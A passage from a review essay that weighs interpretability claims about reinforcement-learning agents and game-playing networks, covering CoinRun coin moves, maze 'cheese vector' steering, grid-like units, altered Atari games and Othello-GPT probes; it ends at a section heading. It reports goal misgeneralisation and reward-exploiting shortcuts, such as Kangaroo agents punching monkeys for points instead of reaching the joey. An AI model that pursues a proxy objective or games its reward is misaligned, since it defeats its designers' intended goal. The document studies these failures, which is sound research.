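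Later CoinRun experiments changed the diversity of training in another way, by moving the coin. They measured the agents' behavior but not how interpretable the features were, so they don't test the hypothesis.

### Moving the coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that simply heads right. Hilton and colleagues had noticed that such coincidences make attributions ambiguous. For example, if the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall nearby, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The estimates would be about the same, but the feature maps would look very different.

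In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random but reachable places. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different objective from the one its designers rewarded.

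Because an agent running right will hit some coins by accident, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so "ignores the coin" may be slightly too strong. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small gap could be due only to better avoidance of monsters and lava.

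Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere.

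"The agent moves right" is a claim about strategy, but the agents could instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through to the other side, so the claim is upheld.

The critic behaved differently, giving its highest value just before the wall, where the coin normally is, but the actor kept going. A map of the value estimate can therefore be accurate and still mislead people about what the agent will do. This is a serious problem for interpretations like the "tunneling mode" in Breakout, which came from a critic's map.

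Langosco and colleagues also made gradient maps of their own critic. The maps consistently marked the end wall and occasionally the coin. From these alone, they could conclude only that the wall seemed more important. They got a clearer answer by comparing the critic's average estimate with and without a coin on the screen, using 950 images. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimate at any stage of the level.

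### What the moved coin contradicts

These were new agents, so the results might not have applied to the network that Hilton and colleagues had analysed. But members of Langosco's team also ran that published network in the altered game, and it too went past the coin to the end of the level unless it happened to run into the coin. The altered game uses a slightly different version of CoinRun from the one the network had trained on. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, because a network that couldn't handle the new version would have had trouble finishing the levels.

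The result affects some readings of the feature maps and leaves others alone:

| Reading of the maps of Hilton and colleagues' network | Level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the features detect buzzsaws and left-moving enemies, and help the agent avoid them | Representation, with a mechanistic part | Upheld by the edits; the moved coin has no bearing on it |
| One of the features detects coins | Representation | Untested, since no edit removed this feature |
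| A visible coin raises the value estimate on ordinary levels | Location | Untested; the comparison of 950 images used a different network |
| The agent heads for the coin | Strategy | Contradicted |

The contradicted claim, that the agent would follow a coin placed elsewhere, shouldn't count as a failed claim by Hilton and colleagues, because they never made it. They described positive attribution as "good news" about finishing the level, which fits a coin that merely signals the end. A viewer would naturally make the stronger claim, as with the invisible opponent in Pong. Their success with buzzsaws also can't be assumed to extend to the coin. An agent that doesn't avoid buzzsaws dies, so training had to produce some way of detecting them, but an agent could earn full reward without ever detecting a coin.

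### The cheese channels of a maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They trained other networks with the cheese anywhere in a larger region around the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goals inside one of these networks, which had a training region of 5 by 5 squares.

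Unlike the CoinRun agents, this one often changed course to reach its target. Mini and colleagues ran it in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the split, they correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes held back for testing.

They concluded that the network "pursues multiple context-dependent goals". The test supports the claim that distance influences which way the agent goes. It does not show that the network has these goals, because a single rule that combines a drift towards the top right with a pull from nearby cheese would produce the same statistics.

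Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations each. They picked out by eye 11 channels that activated wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels carry only the cheese's position, they copied the channels' activations from one maze into another. If they do, a copy from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, and a copy from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should often send the agent a different way.

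Across 200 mazes, copying the channels' values from a maze with the cheese in a different position changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same position. The difference supports the claim that the channels represent the cheese's position and that the agent uses it. The 11% narrows that claim, because the channels must also carry something else that affects the agent's move.

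### Steering with one number

Mini and colleagues changed a single activation out of 32,768. They set one position in channel 55 to +5.5, as though there were cheese at the matching point in the maze, and the agent often went there instead of to the real cheese.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the maze, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the probability that the agent would walk straight there. They took the geometric mean over the steps to make long and short routes comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

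These figures are per-step probabilities, so the chance of walking to a square without a wrong move or pause falls with distance. For a square ten steps away, a score of 0.647 gives a chance of 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, and a score of 0.695 gives 2.6%. The agent may still arrive after a detour, so these percentages understate how well steering works, but the edit only influences the agent and does not fully control it. The edit also worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top right corner.

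Placing cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, and Mini and colleagues concluded that they had not found all the relevant circuits. Their own experiments therefore show that the 11 channels are only part of how the network represents its goal, much as the buzzsaw feature was only one way of detecting buzzsaws.

A second kind of edit worked when applied one way but not in reverse. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference between the two sets of activations the cheese vector. Subtracting it in 100 mazes made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

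Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as taking the cheese out of the maze, so it may only hide the cheese from the later layers. This makes it hard to think of the vectors as controlling how much the agent "wants" something. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations and write of the network's "internal motivational API". The experiments support a more modest description, in which the channels carry the cheese's location and the later layers turn that into movement. They do not show whether the channels represent a goal or just an object that the agent perceives and tends to approach.

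### Grid-like units in a navigating agent

A third case began earlier and involves a much bigger claim. Mammals have *grid cells*, brain cells that each fire whenever the animal is at one of many evenly spaced points that form a triangular lattice over the floor. Neuroscientists think these cells help an animal keep track of its position from its own movements (path integration). They may also help it work out a direct route to a remembered place (vector-based navigation).

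Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a network to path integrate in a simulated 2.2-metre square room. The network received its starting position and then only velocities. It had to reproduce the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which fires around one spot in the room, and of cells that signal which way the animal is facing. This part of the training used correct answers rather than rewards. Of the 512 units in one layer, 129 (25.2%) had significantly grid-like activity.

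The researchers retrained the network 100 times and found that an average of 23% of the layer's units were grid-like. They reported that no grid-like units appeared without regularisation, such as dropout, which in their main setup switched off a random half of the layer's units at every step. They still concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

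They then built this network into an agent trained by reward to find a hidden goal. The agent's policy network received the layer's current activity and its stored activity from when the agent last reached the goal. DeepMind (2018), where most of the team worked, presented the agent as a way to test the theory that grid cells support vector-based navigation.

Banino and colleagues had four pieces of evidence that the agent navigates this way:

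- When they replaced the stored goal activity with activity from some other place, the agent went directly there and circled around, although there was no goal.
- When they withheld the goal activity, performance dropped sharply.
- Probes could read the distance and direction of the goal from the policy network, and did so better than in a comparison agent that used place cells.
- Silencing the most grid-like units in the goal activity did more harm than silencing units that weren't grid-like.

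Inserting a false goal is an excellent internal intervention because it tests a specific prediction that could easily have failed. The result supports the claim that the agent uses the stored activity as a destination, but a position code of any shape could serve that purpose. Only the silencing experiment directly tests whether the grid-like units matter more than the others.

### Eleven thousand networks

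In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) questioned whether path integration produces grid cells in trained networks. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training algorithms and targets. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit that scored above 0.8 for grid-like symmetry. That threshold was lenient, since some units passed it without any repeating pattern.

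Whether a network developed grids depended on the output it was trained to produce. Networks that had to output plain coordinates didn't develop them, and neither did networks whose simulated place cells had a simple bell-shaped response. Grids appeared when each place cell had an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, meaning its activity was highest at its own spot and dipped below the baseline in a ring around it. Most of the networks that developed grids used one version of this shape, the *difference of softmaxes*.

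The explanation lies in how the targets at different places correlate. With simple bell-shaped targets, the strongest component of the correlations is uniform across the room, so nothing favours a repeating pattern. Adding an inhibitory surround weakens the uniform component and can make a component with a particular spacing the strongest. Units trained to reproduce such targets tend to adopt that spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues could increase the distance between grid points by widening the place cells, so the spacing comes from the programmer's choice of width rather than from the task.

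Among 1,086 runs with a closely related target, a difference of two bell curves tuned to resemble the successful shape, only one matched the best networks. Two more runs with the same settings but different random starting points did not. Each network also developed only one grid spacing, whereas a brain has several. When the researchers made the place cells more realistic, with varied widths and several firing spots each, the networks still tracked position well but the grids disappeared.

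The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so the low success rate probably isn't due to an unlucky choice of settings. This result contradicts the claim that training a generic network to path integrate produces grid cells.

### The reply

Much of the criticism concerned a research group at Stanford, not Banino and colleagues. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) made that group's case in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. In all three of the quite different architectures they trained, broad place cells gave square grids, adding an inhibitory surround gave irregular patterns, and also forbidding negative activity gave hexagonal grids. They argue that these constraints are simple and biologically plausible, and that a mathematical theory predicts the pattern each produces.

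Both sides agree that the shape of the target matters. One of the three architectures doesn't path integrate, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' point that the target can produce grids without the task. The Stanford summary is inconsistent about the target's role. Its opening highlight attributes the grids to path integration with non-negative activity, but a later paragraph also lists the centre-surround outputs as essential.

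The Stanford group also wrote a direct response. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), its three main points were that the theory already contained the critics' findings, that bell-shaped targets can produce lattices if the settings are suitable, and that the difference-of-softmaxes result is robust to the width of the place cells.

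The response tested widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while the critics tested 8 to 20 and repeated their test with larger networks to match the Stanford settings. Grids could well be stable near the chosen width and vanish further away. For bell-shaped targets, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the new demonstration used a more complex architecture, like that of Banino and colleagues, with 50% dropout. Its lattices were square, and they disappeared when the critics reduced the dropout or changed the learning rate, although the network still tracked position.

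According to the theory, forbidding negative activity should favour hexagonal grids over square ones, but in these runs it raised scores for square patterns more than for hexagonal ones. The theory therefore describes a real tendency but does not reliably predict what a trained network will do.

The dispute is about what a pattern in a trained network can prove, and these findings don't rule out a role for grid cells in path integration in animals. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, argues that grid cells are the most efficient code for position that also supports path integration. It also warns that a pattern in a trained network may result from many different choices in architecture, training or regularisation.

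### What remains of the navigation claim

In their reply, Sorscher and colleagues also found that Banino and colleagues' units scored no higher for grid-like symmetry than smoothed random noise. Banino and colleagues had compared their units with maps in which they shuffled the patches of activity, and 25.2% of the units passed. Smooth random blobs sometimes form a roughly hexagonal arrangement by chance, so whether the units look unusually grid-like depends on the comparison.

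Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like activity in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They took this as a sign that grids are a generally effective code. It could equally mean that the usual measure detects grids too easily, which would fit the comparison with noise. Either way, finding such units in a network is weak evidence that it uses them to navigate.

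The evidence therefore supports only a loose similarity between these units and grid cells. Banino and colleagues' finding that similar units reappear on retraining holds for their setup, and they deserve credit for reporting that it depends on regularisation. Whether the grid pattern itself lets the agent calculate direct routes is harder to judge. The silencing experiment supports this claim, but the units with the highest grid scores may also have carried the most information about position. A fairer test would silence either grid-like units or other units that are equally informative about position, and compare how often the agent still takes the direct route.

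## Pong and other Atari games altered to test agents, 2024 to 2026

With the grid-like units, it was hard to tell which of two linked properties mattered. In Pong, it is similarly hard to tell whether the ball or the opponent's paddle matters to an agent, but researchers can separate the two by changing the game. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt did this in 2024, then altered dozens of other Atari games in similar ways. The Pong results are easier to interpret than those from the other games.

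### Agents with readable rules

Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong problem with a type of agent that they call a SCoBot, short for Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agent. A bottleneck here is a stage where all the information has to take a form that people can read. A SCoBot works in three steps:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position.
2. A set of functions chosen by people calculates relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles.
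3. An action selector picks a move based on these numbers.

The action selector starts as a small neural network trained by reward. Another algorithm then turns it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In a skiing game, for example, one agent steers right because it is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

In most of their experiments, the researchers read the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of using the detector. The labels in the tree are therefore reliable, unlike the names the CoinRun researchers gave to features after looking at pictures.

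After finding that the Pong tree compares the two paddles, Delfosse and colleagues examined how the opponent moves. The height of its paddle had a 99.6% correlation with the ball's height and a Kendall coefficient of 96.4%. The Kendall coefficient means that, ignoring ties, when the ball was higher at one moment than at another, the opponent's paddle was also higher in about 98% of cases. The researchers also note that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue.

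These figures come from random play. The link is probably weaker when a strong agent plays, because it wins points with shots the opponent can't reach. But those balls are moving away from the agent, so it doesn't need to know their height then.

### Playing without the opponent

A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first to 21 wins, so scores run from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues report these averages for the ordinary game:

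| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Network that reads pixels (PPO) | 16.4 |
| SCoBot that receives all objects | 17.2 |
| SCoBot that doesn't receive the opponent | 17.5 |
| Human reference score | 14.6 |
| Random play | −20.7 |

When the opponent was invisible, the pixel network fell to the level of random play, which meant losing almost every point, though Delfosse and colleagues give no exact scores. The SCoBot that received all objects did no better, but unlike with the pixel network, the researchers could see what was wrong and remove the opponent from its input.

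The SCoBot whose input left out the opponent could play both versions. It won by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to catch. This shows that an agent can beat an invisible opponent without knowing where it is. It doesn't show how an agent copes with an unfamiliar screen, because hiding the opponent doesn't change this agent's input.

Delfosse and colleagues also gave SCoBots an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball. They report that these agents mastered the game without relying on the opponent. Agents can therefore learn quite different ways of playing Pong well.

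### An opponent that stops moving

Delfosse and colleagues introduced a second version, which helps answer the objection that a screen without the opponent was simply unfamiliar. In this version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. *HackAtari* explains that while the ball is travelling towards the agent, a program keeps resetting the opponent to the position where it hit the ball. After the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again.

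This version of Pong changes how the opponent's paddle moves but not how any object looks. An agent that follows the ball should play about as well as before, while one that follows the opponent's paddle should often end up at the wrong height. In *HackAtari*, the average score of PPO agents trained on the original game fell from 16.0 there to −12.6 on the altered version. PPO agents trained on the altered version scored 18.1, so it is not too hard for the algorithm to learn.

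A few people also played both versions. They averaged −13.7 on the original and −12.2 on the altered game, so the change didn't make it harder for them. But they lost heavily in both, and the agents' scores fell only to about the same level.

This answers most of the objection. Some arrangements are still unusual, such as the ball at the top of the screen and the opponent at the bottom. But if the opponent's position can disrupt a network's play this badly, the network must depend on it somehow. The most plausible explanation is still that the network uses it to locate the ball. Recording where the agent's paddle goes would test this more directly than the score does. If the agent uses the opponent to locate the ball, its paddle should line up with the frozen opponent.

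The PPO agents still did better than random play, which scored −20.1 on this version, possibly because the frozen paddle marks where the ball started and so still predicts flat shots fairly well. The opponent may also be easier to beat when it starts from an old position.

In 2025, Blüml and colleagues ran the frozen-opponent test on six kinds of agent, including three variants of DQN (C51, i-DQN and MDQN) and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed for training on many computers at once.

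| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops moving |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents collapsed, but IMPALA's small drop is within the margin of error. It is unclear why IMPALA differed. According to the study's main text, it had a more complex network than the others, which might explain the difference. But the appendix lists an IMPALA-style network for the PPO agent too. If that is correct, the network's design can't be the whole explanation. IMPALA was also a weaker player than most of the others to begin with, so it may have learned a different way to play.

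### Verdicts on the Pong claims

Delfosse and colleagues say their heat maps are in line with those in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, but the earlier researchers interpreted their Pong maps differently. Their strongest agent won all 100 test games 21–0. In nearly every round, it hit the ball once, sent it bouncing past the opponent, and retreated to the lower right corner. The researchers concluded that the agent mostly wasn't reacting to the ball. They also studied an agent with much less training. The ball was bright on this agent's maps as the agent moved to meet it, so they concluded that it was tracking the ball.

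Winning every round in the same way suggests a memorised routine, like the "precise series of actions" that Greydanus and colleagues described in 2017. The pixel-reading agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested are very unlikely to have played this way, because their version of Pong repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of using its new one, which would soon disrupt a fixed routine. The agents had to rely on something on the screen, and the opponent's paddle was a convenient guide.

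| Claim | Agents concerned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's paddle affects the output | Pixel-reading agents of Delfosse and colleagues | Upheld |
| The agent follows the ball and looks at the opponent only to aim | The same agents | Contradicted |
| Pong agents use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball | Pong agents in general | Narrowed, since IMPALA hardly changed |
| The agent has overfit to its particular opponent | The agent of Greydanus and colleagues | Untested |
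| Before the kill shot, the agent attends to little besides its own paddle | The same agent | Untested |
| The less-trained agent tracks the ball | An agent in *Visual Rationalizations* | Untested |

Most of the later agents did worse against an opponent that moved differently, which is consistent with the overfitting claim by Greydanus and colleagues. But they based that claim on a saliency map where the agent's own paddle was bright and almost everything else was dark. If their agent had been using the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height at that moment, that paddle should have been bright too, unless the agent was relying on its memory. The later tests support a similar conclusion about other agents, but they don't confirm the reasoning behind the original claim.

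Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure "goal misalignment" and compare it to that of the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. The comparison is questionable, because the CoinRun agents still played competently while heading for the wrong place. The Pong agents could no longer return the ball, so it seems more likely that they had a poor way of locating it than that they had a different goal.

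### Simplified games and human players

The set of altered games grew from 50 variations of 16 games in *HackAtari* to more than 224 variations of 33 games a year later. Blüml and colleagues recruited players online to check that the changes didn't make the games harder for people, using one variation of each of 15 games. They give the number of participants as 128 in one part of the paper and 134 in another. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15.

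People improved on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranged the maze. Most agents did much worse in most of the games. The researchers measured this as

change = [(new score − random score) − (old score − random score)] / |old score − random score|,

using a separate random score for each version. In Pong, random play scores about −20 in both. PPO therefore went from 38 points above random to 5, a change of −87%, while IMPALA went from 29 points above random to 26, a change of about −10%.

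IMPALA was the most robust pixel-reading agent overall, but its performance still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. The raw scores in the appendix show a fall that large in only nine games, so the tenth presumably comes from adjusting the scores for random play.

Blüml and colleagues chose variations on which most agents did badly, so their results don't estimate how often agents fail when a game changes. The comparison with people is also uneven. People played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights were fixed. The results show that people could handle the changes, but not how much of this came from understanding the original game and how much from learning the new one quickly.

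Agents that receive objects instead of pixels did somewhat better. SCoBots lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Changing an object's colour hardly affected the object-based agents, but they often failed too when a change altered how the game works.

### What a falling score says about an explanation

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts, "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons". If an explanation implies that an agent would cope with a change to the game, a fall in score after that change is good evidence against the explanation. It is much weaker evidence about what the agent was doing instead, because scores can fall for several reasons.

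In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, which leaves a safe route to the top. None of the six agents scored more than 81 points, compared with about 6,000 to 14,000 in the original game. Delfosse and colleagues had already noticed that agents can score more by punching monkeys on the bottom floor than by rescuing the joey. The low scores therefore contradict the claim that these agents are trying to reach the joey, although the agents had learned what the game rewarded.

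*HackAtari* reports that PPO agents trained from scratch on a version of Kangaroo without the monkeys and coconuts also scored zero. These agents had never learned to punch monkeys, so PPO apparently failed to discover the route to the top in the training time available. The same happened in Donkey Kong without the barrels. If agents trained on an altered game do as badly as agents trained on the original, the low scores are hard to attribute to a shortcut.

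Sometimes an agent may fail a test only because it doesn't recognise something. When the researchers coloured the player's boxer red in Boxing, all six agents fell from between 77 and 99 points to slightly below zero. They probably no longer recognised their own boxer, so the drop is little evidence of how they had been fighting. In Space Invaders, moving the shields sideways by one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, while PPO scored about the same as before. An agent could have used the shields sensibly, as cover, and still failed because it had learned their exact position too rigidly.

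Small details of how a game is altered can also change an agent's score. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, PPO normally scored 31. It scored 39 in one version with stopped cars and about 8 in another. A researcher who tested only one of these versions could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the agent needs moving traffic.

Two groups also got conflicting results on Breakout. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, DQN agents lost nearly all their reward when the bricks changed colour, while PPO agents were unaffected. When Blüml and colleagues made all the bricks red, neither PPO nor DQN did worse, and DQN scored 144 compared with 123 on the original game. The two groups may have used different colours, and because these agents usually receive the game in grayscale, only the change in brightness would matter.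 The earlier result still supports the maps of the agents tested in that paper, but it doesn't show that DQN agents in general depend on brick colour.

The frozen opponent in Pong avoids most of these problems. It doesn't change how any object looks, agents trained on the new version play it well, and the two explanations predict different results. Few of the other variations have all three advantages. Blüml and colleagues designed most of them to test whether agents cope with change, not to decide between two particular explanations of how an agent plays.

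### Later tests and the lack of replication

Largely the same group later rebuilt 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly instead of changing values in the console's memory. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on 15 of these games and tested them on altered versions. Performance fell under most of the changes. The changes were more varied than before, and some made a game harder or altered its rewards. The researchers warn that such changes can alter the goal or the best strategy, which makes the results ambiguous.

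They also say that trained agents can't simply move between the original games and the rebuilt ones, because tiny differences in implementation can break them. A fall in score on an altered game is therefore not necessarily evidence of a shortcut, since the agent may have failed for reasons unrelated to the cue the researcher meant to test.

No independent group seems to have published a replication or detailed criticism of the Pong tests or the larger study. The closest outside evidence comes from *Attention Trajectories*, which used its own version of Pong and mapped what mattered to its agents' output throughout training. At first, the displayed scores mattered most. The ball became important next, followed by the opponent's paddle and finally the agent's own paddle, at about the time play improved. The opponent therefore mattered to these agents too, but *Attention Trajectories* did not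 hide it or stop it moving, so it is unknown whether the agents used it to locate the ball.

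## Board knowledge and planning in networks that play Othello, chess and Sokoban, 2022 to 2026

The altered versions of Pong showed what agents depended on, but the researchers did not trace how the networks located the ball. Studies of board games and puzzles have mostly examined what happens inside the network. Since 2022, researchers have claimed that some networks store the position of every disc on a board, or a plan for dozens of moves. They usually tested these claims by editing the stored information and checking whether the network's moves changed to match. The claims have held up better than most interpretations of heat maps, but several had to be narrowed.

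### A network that has only seen lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, if four neighbouring squares in a row are empty, white, white and black, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black.

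In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next move in Othello games. The network, called Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, with no board, no rules and no reward for winning. The researchers trained one version on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

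The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games ranked an illegal move first in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

Knowing the board would help with this task, but a list of moves doesn't give the board directly, because a disc can change colour many times. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes built as small neural networks misclassified as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, these more powerful probes misclassified 26% of squares, so they could not have worked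 out the board by themselves.

### Changing one square

To find out whether the network uses the stored board, Li and colleagues changed the stored colour of one square and left the list of moves as it was:

1. They ran the network on an unfinished game and read the board with the probe.
2. They picked one square, such as E6, and a new colour for it.
3. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported the new colour. They repeated this in each later layer, because the network otherwise tended to restore the old colour.
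4. They worked out the legal moves on the altered board and compared them with the same number of the network's top predictions.

In the row of four squares, suppose the edit changes the disc next to the empty square from white to black. Black would then trap nothing in that row by playing in the empty square. A network that uses the stored board should stop predicting that move, unless another line makes it legal.

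Over 1,000 test positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. On another 1,000 boards that can't arise in a real game, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized responses to those boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses the stored board to choose its predictions.

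### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this was wrong, because the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe can read this almost perfectly.

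A little algebra shows why the colours looked nonlinear. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t.

A linear probe can add *m* (whether a disc belongs to the player to move) and *t* (whose turn it is), but it can't multiply them. If the network stores the two separately, the probe can read who owns a disc but not its colour, which depends on the product of *m* and *t*.

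Linear probes correctly classified up to 99.6% of squares when trained to label them "mine", "yours" or "empty", compared with about 75% when trained to label them by colour. Nanda and colleagues also used a simpler method to edit the network's representation of the board. They changed a disc's owner by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer, which gave 0.10 errors per position. They could also erase a disc, which gave 0.02 errors per position.

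The second team was not fully independent of the first. Martin Wattenberg is an author of both papers, and Nanda and colleagues studied the network that Li and colleagues had released. In his first account, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes the work as a personal project and thanks Li, Wattenberg and another of the original authors for comments. Still, the second team contradicted one of the first paper's main conclusions, and its simpler edits could have failed.

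Other researchers have since found that different networks also represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, repeated the edits on networks they had trained themselves.

Chawla and colleagues trained some of these networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the outermost two trapped discs change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Probes trained on one game could be used to edit the stored board of the other almost as well as the matching probes. A third variant kept the rules but shuffled the names of the squares. The probes for the two versions had a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation in each layer raised this to 0.98, compared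 with 0.68 for random probes given the same treatment. The networks had therefore learned much the same board under both sets of names.

### How much of the board a simple rule can guess

Accuracy figures for probes can be misleading, because much of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well one can predict each square from who placed a disc there, ignoring all later colour changes. This was right about 80% of the time. Garg then measured how much of the remaining gap each probe closed:

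share of gap closed = (accuracy of probe − accuracy of simple rule) / (1 − accuracy of simple rule).

| What the probe reads | Type of probe | Accuracy | Simple rule | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 74% | 80% | −30% |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99% | 81% | 92% |

The linear colour probe was less accurate than the simple rule, so its 74% accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. The ownership result is much stronger evidence, because a probe can't reach 99% without information about which discs have been flipped.

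The 45% for the nonlinear colour probe probably understates the first paper's result. Garg trained on fewer positions, about 4,700 per square, and describes the results as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best probe classified 98.3% of squares correctly, which would close roughly 90% of the gap if the simple rule did as well on their positions as on Garg's.

### A bag of rules

Othello-GPT can't keep track of a game as a person would, by updating the board after every move, because it has only eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves. By the time the network has computed one board, it has no layers left to update that board for the next move.

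In 2024, Lin and colleagues proposed that the network instead combines many small rules, each tied to particular squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a certain neuron pushes the stored values of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network then have to correct it.

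This "bag of heuristics" counts against the idea that Othello-GPT learned the rules in a short, general form. People have also taken it as evidence that the network has no real model of the game, but many crude rules can together produce an accurate board, and the edits show that the network uses that board. The dispute is partly about whether "world model" means an accurate record of the board or a compact representation of how the board changes.

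Singh and colleagues tested the rules on a larger scale. Two of them had also worked on the 2024 analysis, so this was not an independent check. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the state of the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

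They also tested whether particular neurons behave as their trees predict. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of discs that each make a move there legal, and silenced the neurons that matched the first pattern. The probability of the move fell by 5.7 percentage points in positions with only the first pattern, and by 3.1 points in positions with only the second. The neurons therefore did part of what the trees described, but the effect of silencing them was not very specific, and the network often still predicted the move. The abstract reports a difference of about five to ten times, which fits only some of the measures, and only when the 12 squares nearest the centre are left out.

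Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network predicts moves in more than one way. From about the middle of the game, it often had the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use shortcuts when few empty squares remain. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 for the original predictions, so the shortcuts do not fully replace that representation.

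### Whether the network has a coherent model of the game

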